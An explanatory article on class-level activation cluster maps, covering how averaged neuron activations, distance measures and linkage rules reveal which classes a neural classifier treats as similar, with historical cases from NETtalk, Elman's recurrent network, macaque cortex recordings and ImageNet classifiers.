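# Class-level activation cluster maps: how averaged neuron activations show which classes a classifier treats as similar

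## What a class-level activation cluster map is and how it is made

A class-level activation cluster map shows how similarly a trained neural network responds to the classes of input it has learned to tell apart. To make one, an analyst runs many labelled examples through the network, averages the internal responses for each class, and measures how far apart the averages are. The analyst then sorts the classes so that similar ones are next to each other in a coloured grid with a tree along its edge. For a network that recognises animals, the grid might place cats beside lions and far from elephants. The similarly named class activation map is a different technique, which colours the parts of a single image that most influence a network's decision.

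Researchers have drawn such maps, or similar ones, since the 1980s. The most detailed account of the technique in its present form is in Krug's (2024) doctoral dissertation at Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg, *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*. Krug took the averaging step from brain research. Neuroscientists who record electrical activity at the scalp present the same stimulus many times and average the recordings, so that the noise cancels out and the response to the stimulus remains. In a trained network, averaging removes the peculiarities of individual examples, such as a speaker's voice or the slant of handwriting, and leaves the response that the examples of a class have in common. There is no recording noise to remove, because the same input always produces the same response.

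### Classifiers, layers and neurons

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A standard teaching example uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with ten classes, 0 to 9. During training, the program receives images with their correct labels and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible.

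A neural network does this work in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and the network predicts the class whose neuron has the highest activation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

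Image and speech networks also contain convolutional layers, in which a small set of weights, the filter, slides across the input and produces one number at each position. In an illustration from Krug's dissertation, the input grid has the rows (1, 2, 4, 0), (0, 1, 2, 2), (0, 0, 5, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 8), and the filter has the weights (2, 2) above (0, 3). At the top left corner, the filter covers 1, 2, 0 and 1, and the weighted sum is 2·1 + 2·2 + 0·0 + 3·1 = 9. One step to the right gives 18, and the full output has the rows (9, 18, 14), (2, 21, 14) and (0, 13, 38). This grid is the filter's feature map, and each of its nine positions counts as a neuron. A real convolutional layer has many filters, often hundreds, each with its own feature map. For sound, where the filter slides only along time, a feature map is a row.

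People usually evaluate a trained classifier by counting its errors in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. In a digit classifier's matrix, the cell in row 4 and column 9 holds the number of 4s that the network classified as 9s, and the diagonal holds the number of correct classifications for each class.

### The question behind the map

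A network's errors only partly show which classes it treats as similar. If a digit classifier gets nearly every test image right, most cells off the diagonal of its confusion matrix are zero, and an analyst cannot tell from them whether the network's internal response to a 4 is closer to its response to a 9 or to a 0. The cluster map gives a distance for every pair of classes, including pairs the network never confuses. Analysts can also draw one for any layer, whereas a confusion matrix describes only the final answers.

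Krug argues for using such distances because people can judge them without being able to interpret the activations themselves. Few people can interpret the raw activity of a speech recogniser's hidden layer, but most would expect a spoken "a" to be closer to an "e" than to a "t". If the distances in the network match that expectation, this is some evidence that it has learned sensible acoustic concepts, and if they don't, there is reason to doubt it.

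The argument needs two qualifications. First, as Krug notes, a network whose internal activity differs between two groups of people does not necessarily discriminate between them in its output. Second, a map can match expectations even if the layer does little more than pass its input along. An "a" and an "e", for example, already resemble each other as sounds, so such a layer would also place them close together. Krug counts the input as a layer, so a map of the raw input can serve as a baseline for judging the later layers.

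### From examples to class profiles

The analyst first chooses a layer, which can be complicated because software packages divide networks in different ways. Some list the weighted sum and the activation function as two separate layers. Krug recommends taking the values after the activation function, reasoning that this function gives deep networks most of their expressive power. Krug leaves out layers that only rescale the previous layer's output, such as batch normalisation, because their maps would be redundant. If an architecture groups several operations into one conceptual block, the block's output is usually enough.

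Next, the analyst runs the examples through the network and stores the activations of the chosen layer. Each example yields one list of numbers, a vector with one entry per neuron. Averaging these vectors over all examples of a class gives the class profile, which Krug calls a Neuron Activation Profile. If a(x) is the activation vector for example x, and class c has n_c examples, the profile is

p_c = (1 / n_c) · Σ a(x), with the sum running over all examples x of class c.

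In a layer of three neurons, if two images of a 7 have the activations (0, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 4), their average gives the profile (1, 2, 3). Many analysts then centre the profiles by subtracting each neuron's mean across all the class profiles, which can matter a lot for some distance measures.

The analyst may group the examples of a class by their true label or by the class that the network assigned. A 4 that the network classified as a 9 is included in the profile of the 4s under the first grouping and in the profile of the 9s under the second. Krug also describes a finer grouping by both true and assigned class, which gives each cell of the confusion matrix its own profile. Averaging works poorly for very broad classes. Images of musical instruments, for example, share so few visual features that their mean may retain little that is characteristic of any of them. If a class contains many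 near-duplicates, a random subset of its examples can be enough to estimate the profile.

### Flattening and pooling

A fully connected layer produces a list of activations, but a convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, which the analyst has to turn into a vector. The analyst can flatten the stack by listing the value at every position of every map in a fixed order. The small feature map above becomes the nine numbers 9, 18, 14, 2, 21, 14, 0, 13 and 38. Alternatively, the analyst can pool each map into a single number, most often its mean or its maximum. For the map above, the mean is 14.3 and the maximum is 38.

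Flattening produces a much larger profile than pooling. The convolutional part of VGG16, an image classifier that Krug uses in some experiments, outputs 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions. Flattening these maps gives a profile with 25,088 entries, while pooling them gives one with 512.

Flattening keeps the information about where in the input a feature occurred. The same feature at two different places therefore activates two different neurons, and averaging weakens its activation in both. Suppose a feature map has only two positions, left and right, and half the images of a class produce the activations (10, 0) and the other half (0, 10). The flattened class profile is (5, 5), although no image produced those activations. A second class whose images all respond weakly on both sides, with (5, 5), gets the same profile. Krug discusses this loss because averaging over unaligned data removes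 the features the analyst is looking for, and proposes shifting the activations into alignment before averaging.

Pooling discards information about position, which helps when objects can appear anywhere in the image but also hides differences that are only in position. For example, a filter that responds to closed loops would give similar pooled values for a 6 and a 9, because each has one loop. Their flattened profiles would differ, because the loop is at the bottom of a 6 and at the top of a 9.

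The kind of pooling also affects the result. In the example with two positions, mean pooling still gives both classes the same value, since (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all have the mean 5. Maximum pooling separates the classes if the analyst pools each image before averaging over the class, because the first class then gets 10 and the second gets 5. If the analyst averages first, both classes get 5 again. With mean pooling, the order makes no difference. A description of a map that mentions only "pooled feature maps" therefore omits the kind of pooling and the order of the steps, which can change the result.

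### Distances, and two kinds of map

The analyst then computes the distance between every pair of class profiles. For n classes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for the ten digits and 499,500 for a thousand classes. Krug's cluster maps use Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two profiles. Cosine distance, which compares only the profiles' directions, is a common alternative and can produce a different map. The distances fill a symmetric square table with zeros on the diagonal.

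Hierarchical clustering then puts the classes in order. The algorithm starts with each class in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains, which takes n − 1 merges for n classes. A tree called a dendrogram records the merges, and the height of each join is the distance at which the two groups merged. The plotting software rearranges the rows and columns of the heat map to match the order of the leaves, which are the tips of the tree, and draws the tree along the margin.

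The term "cluster map" refers to two kinds of picture. In a class-by-class map, both the rows and the columns are classes, and each cell's colour shows the distance between two classes' profiles. Krug's example compares the ten digits in a convolutional MNIST classifier, with white for identical profiles and darker red for greater distance. In a class-by-neuron map, the rows are classes, the columns are neurons, and the colour shows the average activation. The rows and columns are clustered separately, so neurons with similar activity across the classes also appear together. Krug prints the same values for an MNIST network in the original order and in sorted order. The unsorted map looks like noise, but blocks of classes that share active neurons are visible in the sorted one.

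The tree of classes is identical in both kinds of map if the analyst uses the same profiles, distance measure and linkage. A class-by-class map gives the exact distance between the digits 4 and 9 but doesn't show which neurons account for it. A class-by-neuron map shows which neurons respond alike to the two digits, though the reader has to estimate the overall distance by eye. Class-by-neuron maps also become unwieldy for flattened convolutional layers, which need tens of thousands of columns, and Krug uses them only for fully connected layers and pooled feature maps.

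### How the linkage rule shapes the tree

After the first merge, the algorithm needs a rule for the distance between groups that contain several classes. This rule is the linkage. SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, offers seven. For two groups u and v, the three most common define the distance as follows:

- Single linkage: the smallest distance between any member of u and any member of v.
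- Complete linkage: the largest such distance.
- Average linkage: the mean of the distances over all pairs with one member from each group.

For example, a layer might have one neuron whose average activations for four classes are A = 0, B = 2, C = 4.5 and D = 7.2. The distances are then 2 between A and B, 2.5 between B and C, 2.7 between C and D, 4.5 between A and C, 5.2 between B and D, and 7.2 between A and D.

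All three rules begin by joining A and B at height 2. Under single linkage, the distance from this pair to C is the distance from its nearer member, B, which is 2.5. That is less than the 2.7 between C and D, so C joins the pair next, and D joins at 2.7. The resulting tree adds one class at a time. Under complete linkage, the distance from the pair to C is the distance from its farther member, A, which is 4.5. C and D are now the closest groups, so they join at 2.7. The two pairs merge last, at 7.2, the distance from A to D.

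Both trees describe the same network, but cutting each into two groups gives {A, B, C} and {D} from the first and {A, B} and {C, D} from the second. Average linkage produces the same two pairs as the second tree but joins them at a lower height, 4.85, the mean of 4.5, 7.2, 2.5 and 5.2.

Such differences also appear in larger data sets. Sakai, Winand and colleagues (2014), in *dendsort*, clustered one simulated data set under several linkage rules and got trees that looked quite different. They recommend trying several settings when the structure of the data is unknown. This advice is easy to neglect because every program has a default. SciPy's clustering function defaults to single linkage, while seaborn, a Python plotting library that relies on SciPy, defaults to average linkage. Krug uses complete linkage. A published cluster map that doesn't state its linkage could have used any of these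 rules.

Ward's method, a popular linkage rule, merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups. According to SciPy's documentation, it is correctly defined only for Euclidean distances, as are the centroid and median methods. Single, complete or average linkage is therefore a better choice for cosine distance. When two pairs of groups are equally close, either pair can be merged first, so two programs can build different trees from the same data.

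### How faithfully the tree reproduces the distances

A tree of n classes has n − 1 joins, so it has at most n − 1 different heights to represent n(n − 1)/2 distances, and some distortion is usual. To measure the distortion, statisticians take a second set of distances from the tree, called cophenetic distances. The cophenetic distance between two classes is the height of the join that first puts them in the same group. In the complete-linkage tree above, it is 2 for A and B, 2.7 for C and D, and 7.2 for each of the other four pairs.

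The cophenetic correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the original distances and the cophenetic ones. With x_ij for the original distance between classes i and j, t_ij for the cophenetic distance, and x̄ and t̄ for their means over all pairs, it is

c = Σ (x_ij − x̄)(t_ij − t̄) / √( Σ (x_ij − x̄)² · Σ (t_ij − t̄)² ), with the sums running over all pairs i < j.

A value of 1 means that the tree heights rise in exact proportion with the original distances, apart from a constant. For the four classes, the three linkage rules give these results:

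| Linkage | Joins and their heights | Cophenetic correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single | A with B at 2, then C at 2.5, then D at 2.7 | 0.60 |
| Complete | A with B at 2, C with D at 2.7, the two pairs at 7.2 | 0.65 |
| Average | A with B at 2, C with D at 2.7, the two pairs at 4.85 | 0.66 |

None of the three fits well, because the four classes lie along a line at fairly even steps, and no tree can reproduce that arrangement. Single linkage places A and D at 2.7, although they are 7.2 apart. Complete linkage places B and C at 7.2, although they are 2.5 apart. It also presents C and D as a pair, even though B and C are closer together. In general, single linkage never overstates a distance and complete linkage never understates one.

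A reader can catch such errors in a class-by-class map because its cells hold the original distances. The cell for B and C would have nearly the same colour as the cell for C and D, however high the tree joins each pair. Where the tree and the cells conflict, the cells are better evidence. The tree also doesn't prove that the classes form a hierarchy, because the algorithm builds a tree from any table of distances. In *Fast optimal leaf ordering for hierarchical clustering*, Bar-Joseph, Gifford and Jaakkola (2001) ran the algorithm on randomly generated numbers for timing tests and still got trees, usually well-balanced ones.

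### Why neighbouring rows need not be similar

The tree in a cluster map determines which groups merge and at what height, but either branch can come first at each join. Flipping a join changes the order of the rows without changing the clustering, so classes in adjacent rows are not necessarily similar. Sakai and colleagues describe assuming that they are as a common misinterpretation. A tree of n classes has n − 1 joins, so it allows 2^(n−1) different orders, which is 8 for four classes and 512 for the ten digits.

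The complete-linkage tree of the four classes allows the order A, B, C, D, but also B, A, D, C, which puts the two most distant classes, A and D, side by side. To judge how similar two classes are from the tree alone, the reader has to trace their branches up to where they join and read the height of that join.

Software can choose among the permitted orders. Bar-Joseph and colleagues, who worked with gene measurements, defined the optimal leaf ordering as the one that maximises the summed similarity of neighbours. For a table of distances, this is the order with the smallest sum of distances between neighbours. Large trees have too many orders to try them all, so their algorithm works upwards from the leaves. For each branch, it stores the best internal order for each possible pair of classes at the two ends. When it joins two branches, it then needs to compare only the ways their ends can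 meet. In the example, the pairs {A, B} and {C, D} can meet with B next to C (a distance of 2.5), A next to C (4.5), B next to D (5.2) or A next to D (7.2). Putting B next to C gives the best order, A, B, C, D, with a total distance of 7.2, compared with 11.9 for B, A, D, C.

The running time grows with the fourth power of the number of leaves, but Bar-Joseph and colleagues reduced it by stopping searches early when they could not improve the ordering. On random data with 1,000 leaves, this cut the ordering time on a 2001 computer from 66 minutes to 102 seconds. SciPy includes the method, but it is off by default because it can be slow on large data sets. Speed is hardly a problem for maps of ten or a hundred classes.

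Sakai and colleagues object that optimal ordering encourages reading along the rows, which causes the misinterpretation, and that it blurs the borders between groups by placing their most similar members next to each other. Their own method starts each branch with its tightest group and adds whatever joins later to the right. They compared the methods on a classic data set of 150 iris flowers from three species, using the same clustering each time. The default order, the optimal order and a third, older method all gave the impression of two large blocks, while their own order gave the impression of three. The species labels only partly support three blocks, because the clustering had put about half the *versicolor* flowers together with *virginica*. The comparison does show that the number of blocks a reader sees on the diagonal can depend on the leaf order alone.

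### A common error with ready-made distance tables

When making a class-by-class map, it is easy to mistakenly pass the square table of distances to a plotting function such as seaborn's clustermap. This function takes rectangular data, treats each row as a data vector, and computes distances between the rows before clustering them. That is correct for a class-by-neuron map, where the rows are class profiles, but with a table of distances, the function calculates distances between rows of distances.

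The mistake comes from how the underlying clustering function, SciPy's linkage, interprets its input. It treats a one-dimensional list as distances and a two-dimensional table as observation vectors, even if the table contains distances. Tsai (2015), in *Hiearchical Clustering issue*, a message on the SciPy developers' mailing list, explained this to a user who had a square distance matrix.

With Euclidean distance, the faulty value for two classes i and j is √(2·d_ij² + Σ (d_ik − d_jk)²), where d is the correct distance and the sum runs over all other classes k. For A and B in the example, this gives √(8 + 4 + 4) = 4, but the correct distance is 2. Under average linkage, the faulty tree has joins at 4, 5.4 and 8.16, and the correct tree has them at 2, 2.7 and 4.85. Both trees group the classes the same way here, which makes the error hard to notice. With more classes, the sum has more terms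 and can outweigh the d_ij term. Two classes then count as similar mainly because they lie at similar distances from all the others, and the order of the merges can change.

To avoid the problem, the analyst converts the square table into the one-dimensional form, which lists each pair once. For the four classes, this is (2, 4.5, 7.2, 2.5, 5.2, 2.7). The linkage function turns this list into a tree, which the analyst passes to seaborn's clustermap as row_linkage and col_linkage. Clustermap then uses the square table only to colour the cells. Calling the linkage function separately also lets the analyst turn on its optimal leaf ordering option.

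## NETtalk and other early uses, 1987 to 2007

Researchers began clustering averaged activations when neural networks had a single hidden layer and a small vocabulary of inputs. Even those networks had too many weights to understand by inspecting them one at a time, so researchers used a cluster tree to summarize what the hidden layer had learned. The best-known early examples are NETtalk, which pronounced English, and a network that predicted words. Both studies printed the tree without a heat map, so readers could not check the joins against the original distances.

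### NETtalk

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described NETtalk, a network that converts written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. This is difficult because the same letter can have different sounds, like the c in "cat" and "city" or the a in "have" and "gave".

NETtalk takes a window of seven letters as input and outputs the phoneme for the middle one, with the three letters on either side as context. Each position has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one of the 29 is on at a time. In total, 203 input units feed a hidden layer of 80 neurons, which feeds 26 output units. Five output units encode stress and syllable boundaries. The other 21 mostly stand for articulatory features, which describe how a speaker produces a sound. A "b", for example,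 is voiced (the vocal cords vibrate), labial (the lips produce it) and a stop (it briefly blocks the air). A "p" has the same features, except that it is not voiced.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg analyzed a network that they had trained on 1,000 common words until it got 95% of the phonemes right. Each input strongly activated about a fifth of the hidden neurons. A few neurons had an obvious role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most contributed to several regularities.

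Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged NETtalk's hidden activations for each letter-to-sound correspondence, meaning a letter paired with the phoneme it stands for. The c in "cat" and the c in "city" belong to different correspondences. The training words contained 79 correspondences, each of which gave a class profile with 80 entries. The researchers clustered the profiles using Euclidean distance and complete linkage. The tree's main division separated the vowels completely from the consonants. The vowel profiles grouped mainly by letter, while the consonant profiles grouped more by the similarity of their sounds.

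Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and the two researchers could not find neurons in different networks that had the same function. The three trees nevertheless had the same hierarchies, with some differences in detail. This is possible because shuffling the 80 hidden neurons would not change the Euclidean distance between any two profiles. An analyst can therefore compare two networks without first matching up their neurons. Sejnowski and Rosenberg give no figure for how closely the trees agreed, so their result is better evidence that the main divisions are stable than that the small branches are.

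### What the NETtalk groups depended on

The output coding might explain part of this tree. The 26 output units describe vowels by height (high, medium or low) and consonants by types such as stop or nasal. The network had to produce different features for the two groups, so its hidden layer could easily separate them.

A companion study, Rosenberg's *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (1987), largely rules out articulatory features in the output coding as the source of the main split, between vowels and consonants. Rosenberg trained a version of NETtalk in which each phoneme had its own output unit, so the coding contained no such features. He ran 1,000 new words through the network and averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 phonemes, leaving out the roughly 10% of cases that the network got wrong. He measured the distance between two profiles as 1 − r,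 where r is their correlation. The vowels and consonants separated again, apart from two sounds that ended up on the consonant side.

The smaller groups, however, were almost the reverse of those in the main study:

| | NETtalk with articulatory outputs | NETtalk with one output unit per phoneme |
|---|---|---|
| Class profiles | 79 letter-to-sound correspondences | 48 phonemes |
| Distance measure | Euclidean | 1 − r |
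| Linkage | Complete | Average (Rosenberg calls it "centroid") |
| Main division | Vowels and consonants | Vowels and consonants |
| Vowels group by | Letter | Position and height of the tongue |
| Consonants group by | Mainly sound | Mainly typical letter |

In the second network, for instance, the opening sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test" formed one group. English spellings of all five sounds can include a t, as in "nature" (the "chin" sound) and "nation" (the "shin" sound). The linkage method probably does not explain the difference between the trees, because Rosenberg got similar results with complete linkage. The classes, distance measure, output coding and training words all differed between the two studies, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences mattered.

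Rosenberg also found that much of the vowel arrangement was already present in the spellings. Vowels made with the tongue in a similar position tend to share letters, so a simple count of which letters stand for which vowels contains much of the same structure. At least part of the network's vowel grouping was therefore available in its input, even though it received no information about tongue position.

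### Elman's word clusters

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) gave each of 29 words its own input unit, so the codes for "cat" and "dog" were as far apart as those for "cat" and "smash". Any groups of words in the hidden layer's activations therefore had to come from the order in which the words appeared.

Elman's program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from templates that specified which kinds of noun and verb could go together. He joined the sentences into one stream of about 27,000 words, without marking the sentence boundaries, and trained a network to predict each next word. The network was recurrent: at each step, its 150 hidden neurons received the current word and a copy of their own previous activations, held in 150 context units.

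Nobody could predict the next word with certainty, so Elman compared the network's output with the actual frequencies of the possible next words. After six passes through the stream, the average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 means identical proportions. He then averaged each word's hidden activations over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages.

The tree had two main branches, nouns and verbs. The verbs divided by whether an object was required, optional or never used. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Among the inanimate nouns, breakable things and food formed separate groups.

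This was surprising because Elman's network recovered noun and verb classes from word order alone, with no information about grammar or meaning. Many linguists held that word order follows from an abstract structure beneath the sentence, and it was plausible that a learner needed considerable innate knowledge to recover that structure. Elman cites the psychologist Jay McClelland's comparison of the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. The result is less remarkable than it would be for natural English, though, because Elman had built categories such as human nouns, food nouns and verbs of destruction into the templates for the sentences.

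Averaging also created a problem, which Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out. Each hidden pattern depends on the current word and the words before it. If "cat" and "mouse" tend to follow the same words, the part of the pattern that comes from the context will have nearly the same average for both. Their profiles could then be similar even in a network that had learned nothing.

To check this, Elman clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual patterns. The tree was the same as before, with all occurrences of each word on a branch of their own, so averaging had not hidden a mixture of unrelated patterns. Running the same sentences through an untrained network and comparing the trees would have answered Plate more directly, but Elman does not report doing so.

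In another test, Elman froze the weights and replaced "man" throughout a new set of sentences with "zog", a word whose code the network had never received. In the resulting tree, "zog" had the same relation to the other words as "man" had before. Its position could only have come from the surrounding words. Elman compares this to a person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its sentence. The test confirms how strongly context shapes these averages, the basis of Plate's warning.

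The individual patterns contained details that averaging had removed. Occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end, and the branch for "girl" was arranged similarly. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland also applied cluster analysis to the hidden patterns of an Elman-type network, trained on strings from a small artificial grammar. They found that the patterns contained information about the whole path through the grammar, insofar as it helped prediction.

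### Whether the network uses the groups

A tree of hidden activations shows which patterns are similar, but it leaves out the weights from the hidden layer to the output. If those weights are close to zero for some neurons, differences in their activations can shape the tree but barely affect the network's answer.

In 1989, Sanger proposed a method called contribution analysis that takes the outgoing weights into account. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, summarise his reasoning: a large activation may contribute little if it passes through a small weight, and a large weight may contribute little if the neuron behind it is barely active. For input i, hidden neuron j and output unit k, Sanger's contribution is

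c_ijk = w_jk · a_ij · (2t_ik − 1),

where w_jk is the weight from the neuron to the output unit, a_ij is the neuron's activation, and t_ik is the correct output, either 0 or 1. The last factor is +1 when the correct output is 1 and −1 when it is 0. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards the correct value, and a negative one pushes it away.

Clustering classes by contributions instead of activations can change the tree. Suppose two hidden neurons have weights of 0.1 and 5 to an output unit whose correct value is 1 for all three of the classes P, Q and R. The class profiles are P = (0.9, 0.2), Q = (0.1, 0.2) and R = (0.9, 0.4). By Euclidean distance, P is 0.2 from R and 0.8 from Q, so P and R join first. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of (0.09, 1) for P, (0.01, 1) for Q and (0.09, 2) for R. P is now 0.08 from Q and 1 from R, so P and Q join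 first because they have nearly the same effect on the output.

Sanger applied his method to a small version of NETtalk. He arranged the contributions in a three-way table indexed by output, hidden neuron and input, and took slices for single outputs or single hidden neurons. He then used principal components analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most, to identify how the network's task was divided among the hidden neurons.

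Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks in which some connections bypass the hidden layers. In such networks, they argue, hidden activations give at best a partial picture. They also found a drawback in Sanger's formula, which includes a factor for the correct answer. The network does not have this information when it processes an input, and in one task, telling apart two interlocking spirals, the factor seemed to obscure how the network had solved the problem. Without it, however, an analyst can't distinguish helpful contributions from harmful ones. Later work on speech recognisers similarly weighted activations by their effect on the prediction.

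The early studies offered some indirect evidence that the groups affected the network's output. Sejnowski and Rosenberg report that a well-trained NETtalk rarely confused a vowel with a consonant, and that a common error was confusing the "th" sounds of "thesis" and "these", which differ only in voicing. In Rosenberg's version, vowel errors and the tree both followed tongue position and height. This match would be unexpected if the output did not depend on these differences in the hidden layer. But similar spellings could have caused both the groups and the errors, so the match does not establish that one led to the other.

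A stronger test would remove the difference between vowel and consonant patterns from the hidden layer and measure the effect on the output. Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead damaged their network by changing all the weights at random. Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect on performance. This shows that the network was robust to random damage, but it doesn't show which groups the network used.

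### Object categories in monkey cortex

Neuroscientists applied the same kind of clustering to recordings from brains. For *Object Category Structure in Response Patterns of Neuronal Population* (2007), Kiani, Esteky and colleagues recorded 674 neurons in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. The monkeys had not been trained to sort objects into categories. They kept their eyes on a fixation point while 1,084 colour images of animals, people, plants and artificial objects appeared for about a tenth of a second each.

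The researchers averaged each neuron's response to an image over about ten presentations. They centred each neuron's responses across the images and rescaled them so that neurons with a wide range of firing rates would not dominate. They then clustered the images using average linkage, with 1 − r as the distance between two images.

The leaves of this tree were single images, unlike those of NETtalk's tree. It was built without category labels, so averaging over a category could not have produced the groups. The top split separated animate from inanimate objects. The animate branch divided into faces, hands and bodies. Faces divided into primate and other faces, and primate faces into human and monkey faces. The bodies of humans, birds and four-limbed animals grouped together, while fish, reptiles and insects formed another group.

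Kiani and colleagues checked the matches numerically by searching the tree for the branch that best fitted each of 23 everyday categories. They measured how much of the category was in the branch and how much of the branch belonged to the category. The best branch for human faces contained 97% of them, and 98% of its images were human faces. The best branch for kitchen utensils contained all 19 utensil images, but they made up only 3% of the branch. Cars were the only inanimate category with a convincing match. The researchers suggest that most of the other inanimate categories had little relevance to a monkey.

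Other distance measures and linkages gave the same basic tree. The categories did not appear when the clustering used the images' pixels, the simulated responses of cells at an early stage of vision, or the responses of 674 artificial units, each tuned to a randomly chosen image. Simple visual similarity therefore does not explain the categories, and not every set of neurons with complex preferences would produce them.

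Kiani and colleagues also tested whether weighted sums of the neurons' responses could identify an image's category. They trained a linear classifier, which computes such sums, on half of the images. It assigned 86% of the remaining images to the correct category, compared with 50% when the researchers had shuffled the images into arbitrary groups of the same sizes. Neurons that receive signals from this region could therefore identify the categories in this way, though the experiment doesn't show that the monkey's brain does so.

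In 2008, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues compared monkeys and humans who had viewed the same images. They used tables of distances between the images, so they did not need to match a monkey's neurons to a human's, and found that the category clusters corresponded. The monkey and human cluster trees came from completely independent experiments and analyses, according to a summary from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge.

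The meaning of these groups is still open to dispute. In *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure*, Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) concluded from recordings in the same region that similar shape explains the arrangement better than shared meaning. Faces have similar shapes and also belong to one category, so a branch full of faces fits either explanation.

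## ImageNet classifiers: class averages ordered by a known hierarchy

The question of shape versus meaning also arises for image classifiers, and ImageNet is convenient for studying it. ImageNet contains more than 14 million labelled images in over 20,000 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific meanings, such as organism, vertebrate and bird. An analyst therefore has a tree of the classes before looking at any activations.

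In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues used this tree in Blocks, a program for exploring image classifiers. They worked with the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition, which has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. They mostly analyzed AlexNet, which won that competition with five convolutional layers, and GoogLeNet, a later network with 22 layers. Neither network was trained with any information about the hierarchy.

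### The response map

Blocks displays a layer's class averages in a response map, with classes as rows and neurons as columns. It runs the images through the network and averages each filter's feature map over all images of a class. For the class "trolleybus", one filter might have an average feature map of 12 by 12 positions. Blocks shrinks this grid to 4 by 4 and lays out the 16 values as a strip 16 pixels wide and one pixel high. The other filters' strips continue the row, and the other 999 classes fill the remaining rows. Values below a threshold set by the user range from black to light blue, and higher values are yellow.

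Alsallakh and colleagues call a whole filter a "neuron" and its positions "channels", whereas Krug calls each position a neuron. Their method is a compromise between flattening and pooling, since it keeps a rough record of where in the image a filter responded. At 16 pixels per filter, a typical intermediate layer of about 512 filters would still be 8,192 pixels wide, and they estimate that an ordinary screen can show 15 to 20% of the filters.

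The rows follow the WordNet hierarchy. If a data set has no hierarchy, or its hierarchy doesn't reveal a pattern, the user can order the classes with algorithms that use the confusion matrix to place frequently confused classes together. Neither order is computed from the activations of the displayed layer. Unlike Krug, Blocks does not compute distances between class profiles or cluster them.

The response map can therefore be used to test a given hierarchy. If the classes in a WordNet group share active filters, their rows form a visible block. The map is less useful for finding groups that nobody has proposed, because two classes with nearly identical profiles can be hundreds of rows apart if WordNet puts them in different branches. WordNet separates some classes that look alike. Alsallakh and colleagues found two groups of fruit in different branches, and the network often confused images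 from the two.

A fixed order also keeps the rows of the confusion matrix and of every layer's map aligned, so a user can select the birds in one view and find them at the same height in another. Clustering each layer separately would rearrange the rows from map to map.

### Finding the filters that respond to a group

When a user selects a group of classes, Blocks sorts the columns by how well each filter distinguishes the group from everything else. It first adds up each filter's activations over all positions, which gives one response per image. Alsallakh and colleagues then define the relevance of filter N for group G as

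R_G(N) = L / U,

where L is the lower quartile of the filter's responses to images in the group, the value that a quarter of them fall below, and U is the upper quartile of its responses to all other images, the value that a quarter of them exceed. The relevance is high if the filter responds strongly to most images in the group and weakly to most images outside it.

For example, suppose an analyst has five images of wheeled vehicles and five of other things. Two filters give the following responses:

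| | Vehicles | Other images | Mean for vehicles | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 9 | 8 | 6 / 3 = 2 |
| Filter 2 | 0, 1, 20, 20, 24 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 9 | 13 | 1 / 3 = 0.33 |

Filter 2 has the higher mean for vehicles, so it would look brighter in a map of class averages. But it barely responds to two of the five vehicles, and its relevance is much lower. The formula reflects this difference because it uses the responses to individual images, while the map shows only their average.

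However, the formula can miss strong responses to other images. In the example, the highest response to the other images could be 90 instead of 9 without changing the result, because the upper quartile would still be 3. A filter can therefore respond strongly to a second group and still have a high relevance for the first, as long as the second group makes up less than a quarter of the remaining images. The user has to look at the map to notice the response to the second group.

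### What the map showed in GoogLeNet

Alsallakh and colleagues compared an early GoogLeNet layer, inception-1, with a later one, inception-6. They selected the wheeled-vehicle classes and sorted each layer's filters by relevance to that group. No filter in inception-1 singled out the group, and the layer could separate only broader groups. In inception-6, the most relevant filters distinguished wheeled vehicles from the other classes.

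Some filters that responded to vehicles also responded strongly to mammals. The researchers attribute this to the groups' shared pose, meaning the typical position of the object in the image. They found that filters for whole groups often depended on shape, pose or background. Combinations of shape and pose distinguished birds, mammals and insects, while background helped with fishes and geological formations. Colours and some textures occurred in many unrelated classes. These findings favour visual explanations of the groups, because the network could have learned all these features without anything like WordNet's meanings.

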